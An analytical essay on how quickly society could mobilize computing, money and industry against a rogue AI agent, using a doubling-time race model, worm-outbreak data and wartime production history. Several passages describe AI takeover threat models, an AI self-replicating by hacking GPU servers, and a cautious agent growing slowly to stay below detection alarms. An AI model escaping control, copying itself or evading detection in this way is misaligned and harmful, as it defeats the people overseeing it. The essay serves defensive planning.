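# Latent and mobilized resources: how long the world would take to bring its superiority to bear on a rogue AI agent

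## What are latent and mobilized resources, and why does the difference matter?

Latent resources are the computing power, money, skills and factories that a society owns but has committed to other uses. Mobilized resources are those it has already assigned to a conflict or emergency and that can affect the outcome now. Scholars of international relations have long used some version of this distinction to explain why rich countries are not always strong. The distinction matters for AI safety because a rogue agent, meaning an AI system that pursues its own ends outside anyone's control, would begin with far fewer resources of almost every kind than humanity has. Whether humanity's advantage protects people depends on how much of its resources it can use in time.

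A car factory has presses, machine tools, electricians and a floor large enough for assembling aircraft, and a government that adds up its industrial strength before a war will include it. But when the enemy's bombers arrive, the factory is still making cars. Before it can add any aircraft to the defence, somebody has to place an order, engineers have to draw up plans and replace the tooling, workers have to learn new jobs, and the finished aircraft has to reach a squadron that has a pilot for it. The factory may matter a great deal in a war of several years, but a three-week war would be over before it stopped making cars.

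A data centre that runs online shops and chatbots is in much the same position. Its processors could search for a rogue agent's copies or test fixes for the software the agent is exploiting, but on the day of the attack they are serving customers.

### The distinction in the study of war

In *The War Potential of Nations* (1956), Klaus Knorr, a political economist at Princeton, divided a country's latent military strength into economic capacity, the will to fight and the administrative skill of its government. His later encyclopedia article, *Military Power Potential*, splits a state's military power at any moment into capabilities ready for immediate use and the ability to produce more. That ability counts only if the state has an opportunity to mobilize it, and mobilizing takes time.

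In Knorr's account, the value of a country's economic capacity in a crisis depends largely on how fast the country can mobilize it, so two economies of equal size can differ greatly in military value. An economy is easier to mobilize if its civilian products already resemble what the armed forces need, and if its labour and machinery move easily from one use to another. Will, or "military motivation", determines how much of those resources a society is prepared to give up. Knorr noted that a peaceful nation may have plenty of this motivation but not act on it until severely provoked. Administrative competence determines how well the armed forces turn men, money and materials into usable force, and how promptly officials make decisions and carry them out.

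The scheme applies fairly easily to AI. Economic capacity means data centres, cash and security engineers. Administrative competence is the ability of companies and governments to find the right machines and people and direct them, sometimes across borders and despite contracts that promise the same capacity to customers. Will is the readiness to interrupt services that people pay for, on evidence that may still be limited. A country or company could have many processors but little administrative competence or will.

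Historical evidence suggests that wealth matters most among these conditions. *Why the Rich Won* (Harrison 2004) compared countries in the two world wars and found that their level of economic development explained most of the variation in how far they mobilized for total war. But a country can start slowly and still mobilize very far in the end, so this finding doesn't show how quickly wealthy countries mobilize.

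The best-known modern version of the distinction comes from *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) by John Mearsheimer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago. Its chapter *Wealth and Power* defines latent power as the "socio-economic ingredients that go into building military power", chiefly wealth and population, and treats a state's effective power as depending on its military forces. Mearsheimer prefers to measure "mobilizable wealth" rather than total wealth, because a peasant economy may produce a great deal but consume most of it immediately.

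He gives three reasons why wealth and force diverge: states convert different portions of their wealth into force, they convert it with different efficiency, and they buy different kinds of forces. Britain is his example of a state that converted little. Between 1840 and 1860 it held close to 70 per cent of the wealth of the European great powers, while France, the nearest competitor, never held more than 16 per cent. But Britain built no army that seriously threatened the continent, and the other powers never formed a coalition against it. His example of different efficiency comes from the Second World War. By 1942 Germany appears to have had an economic advantage of more than three to one over the Soviet Union, but Soviet factories built 24,446 tanks that year, compared with Germany's 9,200.

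Counting processors or dollars on each side of a contest with a rogue agent risks the same mistake as counting steel in 1942. In a study for the research organisation RAND, Tellis and colleagues (2000) noted that some aggregate indices had ranked the Soviet Union and Iraq as significant powers, but the Soviet Union then collapsed from within and Iraq performed dismally in war.

Knorr went further than Mearsheimer on time because he was writing under the threat of nuclear war. In the world wars there was usually time to mobilize. Germany in 1939 produced only a fifth of the volume of combat munitions that it would produce in 1944. An all-out nuclear war, he argued in *Military Power Potential*, would allow no time at all. The decisive blows would fall within days and would destroy or disorganize much of the potential itself, so only forces fully mobilized beforehand could deter an attack.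 Factories and engineers that would be close to decisive in a long war are therefore close to worthless in a war decided within days. A contest with a rogue agent could resemble either kind of war, regardless of the size of humanity's lead.

### Drexler's argument from combined capacity

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, K. Eric Drexler (2019) makes the disparity of resources part of a case for cautious optimism. He proposes that advanced AI will mostly take the form of AI services, which perform bounded tasks on request and pursue no open-ended goals of their own. A superintelligent agent, one whose abilities far exceed those of humans, would then arrive in a world that already had services of comparable ability.

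Drexler starts from a definition by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to make the fear of AI takeover an academic subject. Bostrom lists six skills that would matter most to an AI system trying to take control. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, gives them as intelligence amplification (improving its own intelligence), strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Bostrom calls such a skill a "superpower" only if the agent's capabilities in it "substantially exceed the combined capabilities of the rest of the global civilization", so at most one agent can have a given superpower at any time.

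Drexler uses that relative definition to distinguish supercapabilities from superpowers. A supercapability is an ability that is enormous by present standards, and any superintelligent system will have some. It is a superpower only if nobody else, alone or together, comes close to matching it. For example, a system that could break into every computer of 2019 has a supercapability in hacking, but it has no superpower if the defenders have equally able systems and have used them to rebuild their software.

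Drexler then argues that the rest of the world will normally come out ahead in the comparison. Many groups develop AI, using varied tools and large amounts of computing power, and it is hard to see how one system could end up with most of the resulting capacity. People can also train and run the same AI architecture as often as they like, so a very capable system would have peers, including copies of the same design set to other work. People could use those peers to check and contain it. Drexler allows for an exception if progress accelerates steeply and depends on proprietary tools. A wide gap could then open between the leading developer and everyone else, and a system that escaped from the leader would face much weaker opposition.

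Drexler's conclusion applies to a well-prepared world; he does not conclude that the world is safe just because it has more capacity. To prepare, developers would first run a design competition between attacking and defending teams, both with superintelligent-level tools. The simulations would favour the attackers in quality and give the defenders as large an advantage in quantity as they need. Security services built on the results would then go into operation with ample resources. Continuing surveillance would put reliable upper limits on the physical capabilities of any actor that might prove hostile, and continuing security measures would block threats as they appeared.

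Drexler's phrase "unopposed preparation" means that the defenders prepare while no hostile agent is in a position to interfere, and "anticipatory deployment" means that they put the defences in place before the threat exists. Both phrases describe resources mobilized in advance, which is why Drexler can write, "In a prepared world, mere superintelligence would not confer superpowers." The same claim would not be justified for an unprepared world with the same total processors and money. Drexler calls the scheme an abstract sketch and sets aside whether governments and companies would want to carry it out.

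On this point he and Bostrom are closer than their reputations suggest, since both think that arrangements made beforehand could change the outcome. According to a passage reproduced in a reader's notes on *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's forecast of what a superintelligence would do holds at least in the absence of intellectual peers and of "effective safety measures arranged by humans in advance". The two men differ on how likely such peers and measures are.

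Bostrom's definition also doesn't specify whether the "combined capabilities" of civilization include everything it could eventually bring to bear or only what it can bring to bear this week. If they include everything, a newly escaped agent has no superpower and is not close to having one. But the agent might, for a while, exceed the defenders who are actually at work in a particular field. Such an agent could do great damage without meeting the more demanding reading of Bostrom's definition.

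### The objection

The case against relying on combined capacity runs as follows.

1. Most of the world's superiority over a new rogue agent is latent.
2. Turning latent resources into mobilized ones takes time.
3. Before that time has passed, the agent may take an irreversible step, meaning that it secures a gain or does a harm that later mobilization cannot undo.

If all of this is true, humanity could have an overwhelming advantage in latent resources and still lose something it cannot recover. Drexler could accept that the advantage is mostly latent at present and slow to mobilize, since his remedy is to mobilize early. Readers might conclude from his argument that the agent cannot win simply because the world has more resources, but the objection rules out that inference.

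The claim that most of the world's superiority over a rogue agent is latent can be challenged without assuming that anyone has planned for such an agent. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, ends in one of its branches with AI systems taking over. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects that the scenario lets the leading AI gain almost godlike powers while everyone else's economic and defensive capabilities stay roughly the same. If defences improve along with attacks because banks and hospitals buy better protection against ordinary criminals, then part of the world's superiority is already mobilized and the claim is weaker, to a degree that depends on what they buy. General growth in AI capacity adds to latent resources, but a company that uses its new processors for advertising does not shorten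 anyone's response time.

The agent also has a conversion problem, because it must turn its intelligence into power. *Superintelligence 8* quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubted that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. A clever agent with no money or machines has to acquire them, and its doubling time, the time its resources take to double, may be long or short. It would have an advantage if it could acquire them unnoticed, as in the "covert preparation" phase of Bostrom's takeover scenario, because the defenders would not respond until they noticed a threat.

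### The five stages of the mobilization lag

The mobilization lag is the time from the first hostile act to the moment when redirected resources take effect. It has five stages. In *detection*, somebody notices something wrong, such as an intrusion, missing money or a cluster of processors running work that nobody ordered. In *attribution*, investigators establish that a rogue agent is responsible, rather than a criminal gang, a foreign state or a faulty program. In *decision*, the people with authority over the needed resources choose a response and accept its drawbacks. In *redirection*, operators move machines, funds and staff from their present work to the new task. The last stage is *effect*, when those resources begin to limit what the agent can do, for instance when repaired software reaches the computers that the agent was exploiting.

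The stages can overlap. An administrator may cut off a suspicious account long before anyone knows who is behind it, and a government may release money while the investigation is still going on. Delays at different stages also have different remedies. Knorr's high threshold of provocation delays the decision, and more factories would not shorten that delay. His point about economies that shift easily from one product to another applies to redirection. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World* (2026), Drexler expects AI to bring "vast implementation capacity". If it comes, that capacity should speed up redirection and effect more than it speeds up debate among ministers.

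Until the lag is over, the agent faces only the resources that were ready beforehand. This period is the window, and the defences that people keep ready for it are standing capacity. A security team on duty, with authority to disconnect machines and spare computing power already set aside, has largely completed the decision and redirection stages before the attack begins, though it still has to notice the attack. Drexler's anticipatory deployment amounts to standing capacity on a very large scale, and somebody would have to pay for it during years when there was no visible enemy.

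## How does the length of the delay decide the outcome?

A small model illustrates how the length of the delay, the agent's speed and the defences already in place together affect the outcome. Nobody has measured the model's quantities for a real rogue agent, and a real contest would be more complicated.

Suppose that defenders detect an agent when it controls resources of size A, counted for instance in processors. The agent's resources double every d days, and at size K it can take an irreversible step. The defenders' response takes effect D days after detection. Getting from A to K takes log₂(K/A) doublings, so the agent arrives after d × log₂(K/A) days. It gets there before the response if

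d × log₂(K/A) < D

D is shorter than the whole mobilization lag because it excludes the time before detection. Growth during that time still affects the outcome through A. An agent that has operated unnoticed for a month is larger when somebody finds it, so it has fewer doublings left to make.

If defenders find an agent when it has 1,000 processors and it needs a million, K/A is 1,000, or about ten doublings. The critical doubling time is the delay D divided by the number of doublings. An agent that doubles faster than that reaches a million processors before the response takes effect. The critical doubling time is about 7 hours for a 3-day response, 9 days for a 90-day response, and 55 days for an 18-month response. The table also shows how far two improvements would lower the critical doubling time.

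| Response takes effect after | Critical doubling time | With twice the standing capacity | With half the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 7.2 hours | 6.6 hours | 3.6 hours |
| 90 days | 9.0 days | 8.2 days | 4.5 days |
| 18 months | 55 days | 50 days | 27 days |

In the model, standing capacity raises K, because an agent facing better defences has to grow larger before it can do anything irreversible. The table is based on the assumption, perhaps a generous one, that K rises in proportion to standing capacity. Doubling standing capacity then forces the agent to double once more, which delays an agent that doubles every 5 days by 5 days. Such an agent would reach K on day 50, long before a 90-day response. To hold out until day 90 on standing capacity alone, the defenders would need about 260 times as much of it. They could get the same result by cutting the response to under 50 days.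 Spending on standing capacity that shortens D, such as a security team on duty, therefore helps much more than spending the same amount on raising K.

The condition does not include the total of latent resources. If the world had a hundred times as many processors but K and D stayed the same, the agent would reach K on the same day. The model assumes that the response is large enough to stop the agent once it arrives, which might not be true in a very poor world. Once the response is large enough, more latent resources make no difference, unless the irreversible step requires the agent to outgrow everyone else combined. K would then be roughly the world's total, but doubling that total would delay the agent by only one doubling time. *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026), a paper on containing agents that can launch further agents, gives the general result that the time a defender has to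 act grows only with the logarithm of the population that the defender will tolerate.

A response that is fast enough today may also be too slow later. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a related race, in which AI developers have agreed to hold back and one of them may advance secretly. It separates the delay in detecting the breach from the delay in carrying out a response. In every variant of the model that left the other side some time to respond, that time was shorter after 24 months than at the start.

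### Relaxing the assumptions

The model assumes that the agent keeps doubling at a steady pace. In practice it would run out of processors that it could easily steal or rent, and its growth would slow as it approached that ceiling. If growth follows the usual S-shaped (logistic) curve, a ceiling of twice K delays the agent in reaching K by only one doubling time, and a ceiling 10 per cent above K delays it by about three and a half. A ceiling below K keeps it from ever reaching K, however slow the response is. Defenders who secure idle processors before an attack may therefore gain more than the table suggests, if they lower the ceiling far enough.

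An agent might also fail to grow at all. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) models a population of AI agents that break into computers to run more agents. In each interval, the population N changes by N × (κp − μ), where p is the chance that an attempt to add agents succeeds, κ is the number of agents a success adds for each existing one, and μ is the fraction of agents lost to shutdowns, expired credentials and similar causes. The population grows only if κp is greater than μ.

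If the agents collaborate, p rises with their number, which creates a threshold size that a group must exceed to grow. In one of Crawley and Tanaka's illustrations, a group of 16 agents succeeds in 10 per cent of attempts but needs 20 per cent to replace its losses, so it dies out. A group of more than about 463 of the same agents would grow. Below the threshold, the population has no doubling time and the length of D hardly matters. Just above it, growth is slow at first and then speeds up, so defenders who extrapolated from the early doubling time would overestimate how long they had. Crawley and Tanaka call this a toy theory and do not claim that any existing population is near such a threshold.

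The model also oversimplifies detection, because a fast-growing agent should be easier to notice. Suppose that alarms go off when the agent takes a certain number of processors per day. An agent that doubles twice as fast reaches that rate at half the size, so it has one more doubling to make after the alarm, but each doubling takes half as long. If the slower agent doubled every 9 days and had ten doublings left, it would need 90 days. The faster one would need eleven doublings of 4.5 days each, or about 50 days. Earlier detection therefore makes up for only a little of the time the world loses to faster growth.

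A cautious agent therefore has a reason to grow slowly at first. If it stayed below the alarm rate until it was an eighth of the size it needed, it would have only three doublings left when the defenders noticed it. It would then beat a 90-day response with any doubling time under 30 days. Slow growth is also risky because the agent must stay hidden for longer. Crawley and Tanaka suggest extending their model to account for larger populations being easier to find.

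The response is also unlikely to arrive all at once on day D. Suppose redirected resources start arriving quickly and raise K by its original amount every 30 days. An agent that doubles every 9 days, and would have reached a fixed K on day 90, now reaches the rising K at about day 110. Steady reinforcement can only postpone the result, because the agent's exponential growth eventually overtakes linear growth in K. If the defenders instead doubled K every 18 days, the agent would need 180 days to catch up, and if they doubled it every 9 days, the agent would never catch up.

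Security researchers have considered defenders that multiply in this way. The computer scientist Ahmed Helmy helped develop a model of a beneficial computer worm competing with a malicious one. In the model, whether the beneficial worm contains the malicious one depends on how fast each scans for new machines and how many copies of each exist at the start. Weaver and Ellis, in *White Worms Don't Work*, rejected proposals to release beneficial worms.

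A defender can also take resources away from the agent, and this changes the model more than anything above. The outcome then depends on whether removal is faster than growth. Dushoff and Park (2021), in *Speed and strength of an epidemic intervention*, made this comparison for infectious disease by measuring an intervention's speed on the same scale as the epidemic's exponential growth rate. *The importance of the generation interval in investigating dynamics and control* (2022) applies the idea to coronavirus variants. A measure that removes infections at a constant rate controls a variant if that rate exceeds the variant's growth rate.

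To stop a rogue agent from growing, defenders must remove at least half of its resources in every doubling time. If the agent doubles every 9 days, they must remove a little over 7 per cent a day. Removing resources at half that rate would still double the agent's doubling time, which may allow a larger response to arrive.

The percentage stays the same as the agent grows, but the work increases. Seven per cent of 1,000 processors is 70 a day. Ten doublings later it is more than 70,000 a day, spread over many more owners. A team that could have beaten the agent in the first week may be far too small by the third month. Delay therefore raises the quantity of mobilized resources that defenders need.

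Removal also requires permission. *Models and Analysis of Active Worm Defense* contrasts passive defences, which block or slow a worm, with active defences, which isolate infected machines or patch vulnerable ones without their owners' knowledge. It notes that active defence raises legal and ethical questions on the open internet and may be more practical inside networks owned by a single company or agency. A cloud company can shut down a customer's machines much more easily than a government can clean machines owned by thousands of different people.

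### What computer worms show about the race

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another through a security flaw, without anyone having to open a file. Worms are useful here because researchers have measured both their doubling times and the defenders' delays.

The Slammer worm, also called Sapphire, began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003 through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, reconstructed the outbreak from traffic that reached monitored networks. In the first minute, the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take a second. For Code Red, a worm of July 2001, the number doubled about every 37 minutes. Slammer infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within 10 minutes and at least 75,000 machines in all.

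Slammer's growth did saturate, but too late to help anyone. Going from one machine to 75,000 takes about 16 doublings, which would have taken little more than two minutes at the initial speed. Moore, Paxson and colleagues explain in *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003) that growth slowed after about three minutes because the copies sent so much traffic that they competed with each other for bandwidth.

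People responded quickly by ordinary standards. Within an hour many sites were blocking the worm's traffic, which was easy because the traffic was simple to recognize and used a channel that carried little else of importance. But an hour was more than 400 times Slammer's early doubling time, and even the earliest filters came long after the worm had infected almost every machine it could. Microsoft had also released a repair months before, but defenders had not installed it everywhere. Slammer carried no destructive instructions, but the congestion it caused led to cancelled flights and cash machine failures. Moore and colleagues concluded that system administrators could not conceivably respond to threats this fast and that defences would have to be automatic.

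Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2003) calculated in *Internet Quarantine* how fast a defence against a worm would have to be, using Code Red as their base case. They simulated 360,000 vulnerable machines scattered among the internet's 4.3 billion possible addresses, with each infected machine probing 10 random addresses a second. Their "reaction time" covers detecting the worm, passing on the warning and switching on the defence. They ran each setting at least 100 times and counted infections after 24 hours. Because a worm that finds victims early by luck spreads much faster than average, they planned for the 95th percentile of outbreaks. After four hours without any defence, the average outbreak had reached 55 per cent of vulnerable machines, and the 95th percentile was 80 per cent.

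They compared two defences, assuming at first that each was in place everywhere. Blacklisting blocks the address of each infected machine, so defenders must respond to every new infection separately. Content filtering blocks any message that contains the worm's recognizable code, so one update stops every copy. To keep infections to 1 per cent, blacklisting had to take effect within 20 minutes and filtering within 2 hours.

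Blacklisting is like removing a rogue agent's resources, and filtering is like racing it. With these settings, an infected machine finds a new victim about every 20 minutes on average, and blacklisting works only if it blocks the typical machine before it infects another. Filtering only has to start before the worm has spread too far, as in the race model. The infected population doubles about every 14 minutes, and one machine needs nearly 12 doublings to become 3,600, which is 1 per cent of the total, so the race formula allows about 2 hours and 40 minutes. The simulated limit of 2 hours is stricter at least partly because it allows for outbreaks that spread unusually fast by chance. A real defender facing a rogue agent would need a similar margin.

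Faster worms left much less time. At 100 probes a second, blacklisting had to work within 3 minutes and filtering within 18 minutes to keep infections to 10 per cent. (*Internet Quarantine* elsewhere pairs the 18 minutes with a 1 per cent limit, but scaling down the 2-hour result gives about 12 minutes for 1 per cent, so 10 per cent is probably right.) At 1,000 probes a second, even filtering had to work within 2 minutes.

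All of these figures assume that everyone takes part. Moore and colleagues also placed filters at only the 100 best-connected networks, including the largest internet providers, which covered 99.7 per cent of the paths between networks. A worm sending 100 probes a second still reached at least 18 per cent of vulnerable machines, even with a reaction time of less than a second, because it kept spreading through the unfiltered paths. Filters at half of all customer networks could not limit even Code Red to 10 per cent. The race model has no term for partial participation, but a rogue agent might survive a fast response in the same way if one large cloud company or one country took no part in it.

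Containment also only gives owners time to repair their machines, and repair was far slower during the Code Red outbreak. Most owners took sixteen days to fix the flaw, and thousands of machines were still vulnerable six weeks later.

### Why AI chips are harder to capture than vulnerable machines

Slammer spread quickly because each copy needed so little. The whole worm fitted into one 404-byte packet, and an infected machine could send thousands of these packets every second without waiting for replies. It could infect almost any computer that ran the flawed software.

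An AI system needs much more than the Slammer worm did to copy itself. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) had AI models break into deliberately vulnerable servers and install working copies there. One of the copied models takes up about 119 gigabytes, nearly 300 million times the size of Slammer's packet. The receiving machine must have graphics processors with enough memory to run the model, and only a small fraction of servers on the internet do. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make.

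If every copy found another suitable server immediately, the population could double every 30 to 60 minutes, and ten doublings would take 5 to 10 hours, much less time than a 3-day response. But the experimenters told the models which server to attack. Air and colleagues think that outside the laboratory, the main bottleneck would probably be finding vulnerable servers with the right processors. The shortage of such servers also limits how large the population can grow. AI chips are expensive and often busy, so an owner may notice lost capacity sooner than the owner of an office database would notice a worm.

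An agent could rent processors instead, but its doubling time would then depend on how quickly it could earn or steal money. If finding and paying for processors slowed it to one doubling every two weeks, ten doublings would take 140 days, and a 90-day response would arrive in time.

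## How long have war economies taken to mobilize?

The race model needs a realistic value for D, the delay before a response takes effect. War economies are among the best-documented examples of large responses because governments recorded what their factories made and when. In the American mobilizations of 1917–1918 and 1938–1944, and in the effort since 2022 to make more artillery shells, countries had far more industry than their armed forces were using. Factories that already made the right product, or something close to it, could increase output within months. New plants usually took well over a year to deliver anything, and one has delivered nothing usable after more than three years.

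### The United States, 1938–1944

In 1938 the United States had by far the largest economy of any great power and spent about 1 per cent of it on defence. *The economics of World War II* (Harrison 1998) compares the military's share of national income in six countries from 1939 to 1944. The table shows its American figures alongside the number of military aircraft built, rounded from official production statistics. The 1938 share comes from a VoxEU column by the economist Price Fishback.

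| Year | Military share of output | Military aircraft built |
|---|---|---|
| 1938 | 1% | 1,800 |
| 1939 | 1% | 2,200 |
| 1940 | 2% | 6,000 |
| 1941 | 11% | 19,000 |
| 1942 | 31% | 48,000 |
| 1943 | 42% | 86,000 |
| 1944 | 42% | 96,000 |

Fishback gives 5.1 per cent for 1941, less than half of Harrison's figure. He may be using the government's fiscal year, which then ended in June, before much of that year's increase.

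Aircraft output doubled about every eight months between 1940 and 1942, then took two more years to double again. It peaked in March 1944, when factories delivered more than 9,000 aircraft.

Some of the military's resources came from economic growth rather than from civilians. American output nearly doubled between 1938 and 1944, and Harrison attributes part of that growth to idle capacity, of which the United States had more than the other powers. Even after the military took its 42 per cent, the rest of the economy was roughly as large as the whole economy of 1938. A country whose workers and machines were already busy would have had to give up much more civilian output to mobilize as much.

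In May 1940 President Roosevelt called for 50,000 aircraft a year, but carmakers went on producing civilian cars throughout 1941, making more than three million. Walter Reuther, a leader of the carworkers' union, proposed in December 1940 that the industry use its spare capacity to build 500 fighters a day. The companies objected that few of their machines could make aircraft parts. Civilian car production stopped only in February 1942, two months after the attack on Pearl Harbor and 21 months after Roosevelt's call.

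### Willow Run

The best-known attempt to build aircraft the way cars were built was Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run, near Detroit. In January 1941 Charles Sorensen, Ford's head of production, visited the company that had designed the B-24 Liberator, a four-engined bomber, and became convinced that Ford could make one every hour. Ford broke ground in April 1941. The first complete bomber left the plant 17 months later, in September 1942, and by the end of that year Willow Run had finished only 56. It reached one an hour in the spring of 1944, three years after groundbreaking, when it was making more than 400 bombers a month.

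Ford stamped parts with heavy steel dies, which suited a product that stayed the same for a year or more. But the Army Air Forces kept changing the B-24 as crews reported problems from combat, and each change could require new dies. The plant also needed tens of thousands of workers, many of whom had never worked in a factory. There was little housing nearby, tyre and petrol rationing made the drive from Detroit harder, and many workers soon left for other jobs.

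A plant that has its tools and workers still has to learn to use them well. Wartime aircraft factories are a standard example of "learning by doing", because they needed fewer hours per aircraft as they built more. But the pattern alone doesn't show that large orders made factories more productive, since the military may have sent its orders to factories that were already improving.

Ilzetzki (2024), in *Learning by Necessity*, separated the two explanations using newly digitized archive records of individual production lines. He used shifts in military demand between aircraft with different strategic roles. If the war created a sudden need for long-range bombers, for example, the lines that made them received more orders for reasons unrelated to how well their managers were doing. Economists call such an outside source of variation an instrument, and it let Ilzetzki estimate the effect of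 demand on productivity rather than just the correlation between them.

Ilzetzki found that government orders raised productivity, measured in physical output, and that the gains came mostly from plants near the limits of their capacity. These plants improved their production methods, contracted out more work and reduced absenteeism. In an early version of the study, presented as slides, Ilzetzki (2021) reported that plants with slack mainly used more of their existing capacity. He estimated that productivity rose 0.2 per cent for every 1 per cent increase in demand. If that held for large increases, a plant whose orders doubled would become about 15 per cent more productive, and would need more workers, machines and hours to produce the rest of the additional output.

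Planners who extrapolate from a busy factory's current efficiency may therefore underestimate what it can produce in an emergency. But the learning begins only once a plant exists and has orders to fill, so it doesn't shorten the wait for a building or a machine.

### What the orders before Pearl Harbor achieved

American mobilization for the Second World War began before Pearl Harbor, so measuring the lag from the first hostile act makes it look very short. Harrison's counts of American weapons for 1941 cover only December. American factories made 1,400 combat aircraft that month, more than the 1941 monthly average of Germany, Italy and Japan combined. No country could have reached that rate in the three weeks after Pearl Harbor.

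Foreign customers had paid for some of the growth in American aircraft production. France began buying American fighters in 1938, and when Congress lifted the arms embargo in November 1939, France and Britain ordered aircraft and engines by the thousand and helped finance larger engine plants. Britain took over the French contracts when France fell in June 1940. The P-51 Mustang, later one of the most important American fighters, began as a British order in the spring of 1940.

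The American government then became the main customer. Congress introduced conscription in September 1940 and approved Lend-Lease, which supplied weapons to the Allies at American expense, in March 1941. Washington also paid for new plants and equipment on a very large scale, as *The Economics of America's World War II Mobilization* describes. By 1944 more than half of the workers in manufacturing, mining and construction were on military contracts. Some pre-war orders took so long to fill that they arrived just when the forces needed them. The Navy, for example, ordered the aircraft carrier *Essex* in 1940 and received it on the last day of 1942.

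Harrison's figures also show that this head start was uneven. In December 1941, aircraft production was already at 23 per cent of its 1944 monthly average. Tank production, which had also benefited from British orders, was at 28 per cent of its 1943 average, while rifle production was at only 8 per cent of its 1943 average.

Nineteen months passed between Roosevelt's call for 50,000 aircraft and Pearl Harbor. The early start probably saved at most that much time, because mobilization went more slowly in peacetime than it would have in war. If Roosevelt had waited for the attack, Congress would have voted the money faster and the carmakers would have taken less time to stop making cars. But the United States would still have had to wait for machine tools and buildings. The Allies had to hold out until American output arrived, and Germany and Japan were counting on winning before it did.

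### The United States, 1917–1918

The United States entered the First World War with much less preparation. It declared war on Germany on 6 April 1917 with a regular army of about 127,000 men. Its first troops landed in France in June, but no American division attacked until 28 May 1918, at Cantigny, almost 14 months after the declaration. The first offensive by an American army under its own command began at Saint-Mihiel in September, after 17 months. The war ended two months later, with about two million American soldiers in France.

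American forces in the First World War fought largely with French and British weapons. According to the War Department's statistical summary of 1919, they used 2,250 artillery pieces on the firing line, of which little more than 100 were American-made. American tank crews drove French and British tanks because no American-built tank reached the front before the armistice. American-built combat aircraft first flew over the front in August 1918, and these were British-designed bombers with American engines.

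This was partly a sensible division of labour. France's factories could produce more guns than its shrinking army could man, and ships that didn't have to carry artillery across the Atlantic could carry soldiers. The United States in effect used its allies' mobilized industry while its own was still latent. Without their guns, the two million men would have had very little artillery.

Rifles were the main exception. Remington and Winchester had been making rifles in the United States for the British army, so they already had trained workers and tools paid for by British orders. The War Department modified the British design to fire American ammunition, and the first of the new rifles came off the line in August 1917, only four months after the declaration of war.

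### Artillery shells since 2022

When Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States was making 14,000 155 mm shells a month, the standard calibre for NATO howitzers. It set a goal of making 100,000 a month by October 2025. According to Defense Daily's *Army's Goal To Build 100,000 155mm Rounds Per Month Delayed To Mid-2026*, an Army spokesman later said that production had reached 40,000 a month and moved the date to mid-2026, citing difficulties with supply chains and raw materials.

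Production of 155mm shells was 36,000 a month in March 2026, a little over a third of the goal and lower than the spokesman's figure. The 36,000 figure comes from the Department of War Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoW's Capability and Capacity to Produce 155-Millimeter Artillery Ammunition* (2026), published that July and quoted in Altman's *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts* (2026). The Army told journalists that the number was still current in July, according to Portal Obronny's *USA wydały miliardy na amunicję. Produkcja 155 mm wciąż daleko od celu*.

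Output grew faster at first. By the autumn of 2023 the Army reported output of about 28,000 shells a month, twice the pre-war rate and mostly from existing plants. Further growth depended on new plants, and monthly output rose by only another 8,000 over the next two and a half years.

Much of the shortfall comes from one plant in Mesquite, Texas. The Army ordered it from General Dynamics in November 2022, nine months after the invasion of Ukraine, and it opened in May 2024. It was supposed to make 30,000 metal shell bodies a month. By March 2026 the Army had invested $469 million, and the plant had made no shell bodies that met the specification. To save time, General Dynamics had bought machinery for an older shell, the M107, and tried to adapt it to the M795, which is slightly longer and heavier. Army officials knew the process was unproven but accepted the risk because the machinery was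 already available.

The Army forecasts that the three other plants that make shell bodies could together supply only 71,000 a month by September 2026 (Stars and Stripes, 2026). General Dynamics has agreed to put its own money into Mesquite. Portal Obronny describes a reduced plan for 20,000 bodies a month there and capacity for another 9,000 at other suppliers. The capacity at other suppliers probably won't be ready before the end of 2028, six years after the original order.

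Europe's figures look better but are less certain. *NATO Will Raise Artillery Shell Production to 4 Million a Year* (Abramovych 2026), a report for Radio Free Europe's Ukrainian service, puts EU capacity at the start of the full-scale war at 300,000 to 400,000 shells a year, or about 25,000 to 33,000 a month. In March 2023 EU governments promised Ukraine a million shells within a year, but delivered only about half by the deadline. In April 2026 Andrius Kubilius, the EU's defence commissioner, said that the EU had made 2 million artillery rounds the year before, about 167,000 a month, and that Russia had made 4 million. The EU figure would match the European Commission's target for annual capacity by the end of 2025. However, the quotation comes from *Russia's artillery production twice that of all EU countries combined*, a report by the Russian state news agency TASS, and Kubilius may have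 been counting other calibres as well as 155 mm.

Figures for individual companies have a similar problem. The head of Rheinmetall, Germany's largest arms maker, said in April 2026 that its artillery output had risen from 70,000 rounds to 1.1 million a year (Lrytas, *Vokietija dabar gali pagaminti daugiau šaudmenų nei JAV*, 2026). But in November the company cut its production plan from 1.5 million shells a year to about one million (Großwald, *Signal No. 199 · Rheinmetall's shell plan*, 2026). A company already making 1.1 million would be unlikely to plan for fewer, so the April figure probably referred to capacity or a target. The same month, France ordered KNDS to raise one plant's output from 60,000 shells a year to 150,000 by 2029, seven years after the invasion (Großwald, *France Orders KNDS to Raise 155mm Shell Output to 150,000 a Year*, 2026).

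### Where the time went

Western shell production has grown far more slowly since 2022 than aircraft production did in the 1940s, although Western economies are much larger now. The main reason is probably political. After February 1942, American carmakers had little to do but make weapons. Western governments have now paid for more shells but have not ordered any large civilian industry to stop its ordinary work. This fits Knorr's distinction between economic capacity and will.

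Political consent also came slowly in the United States before Pearl Harbor. In August 1941, when Germany controlled most of Europe, the House of Representatives passed an extension of conscripts' service by a single vote. The attack removed most of the opposition within a day, but the country still lacked the factories it could have ordered in 1939 and 1940.

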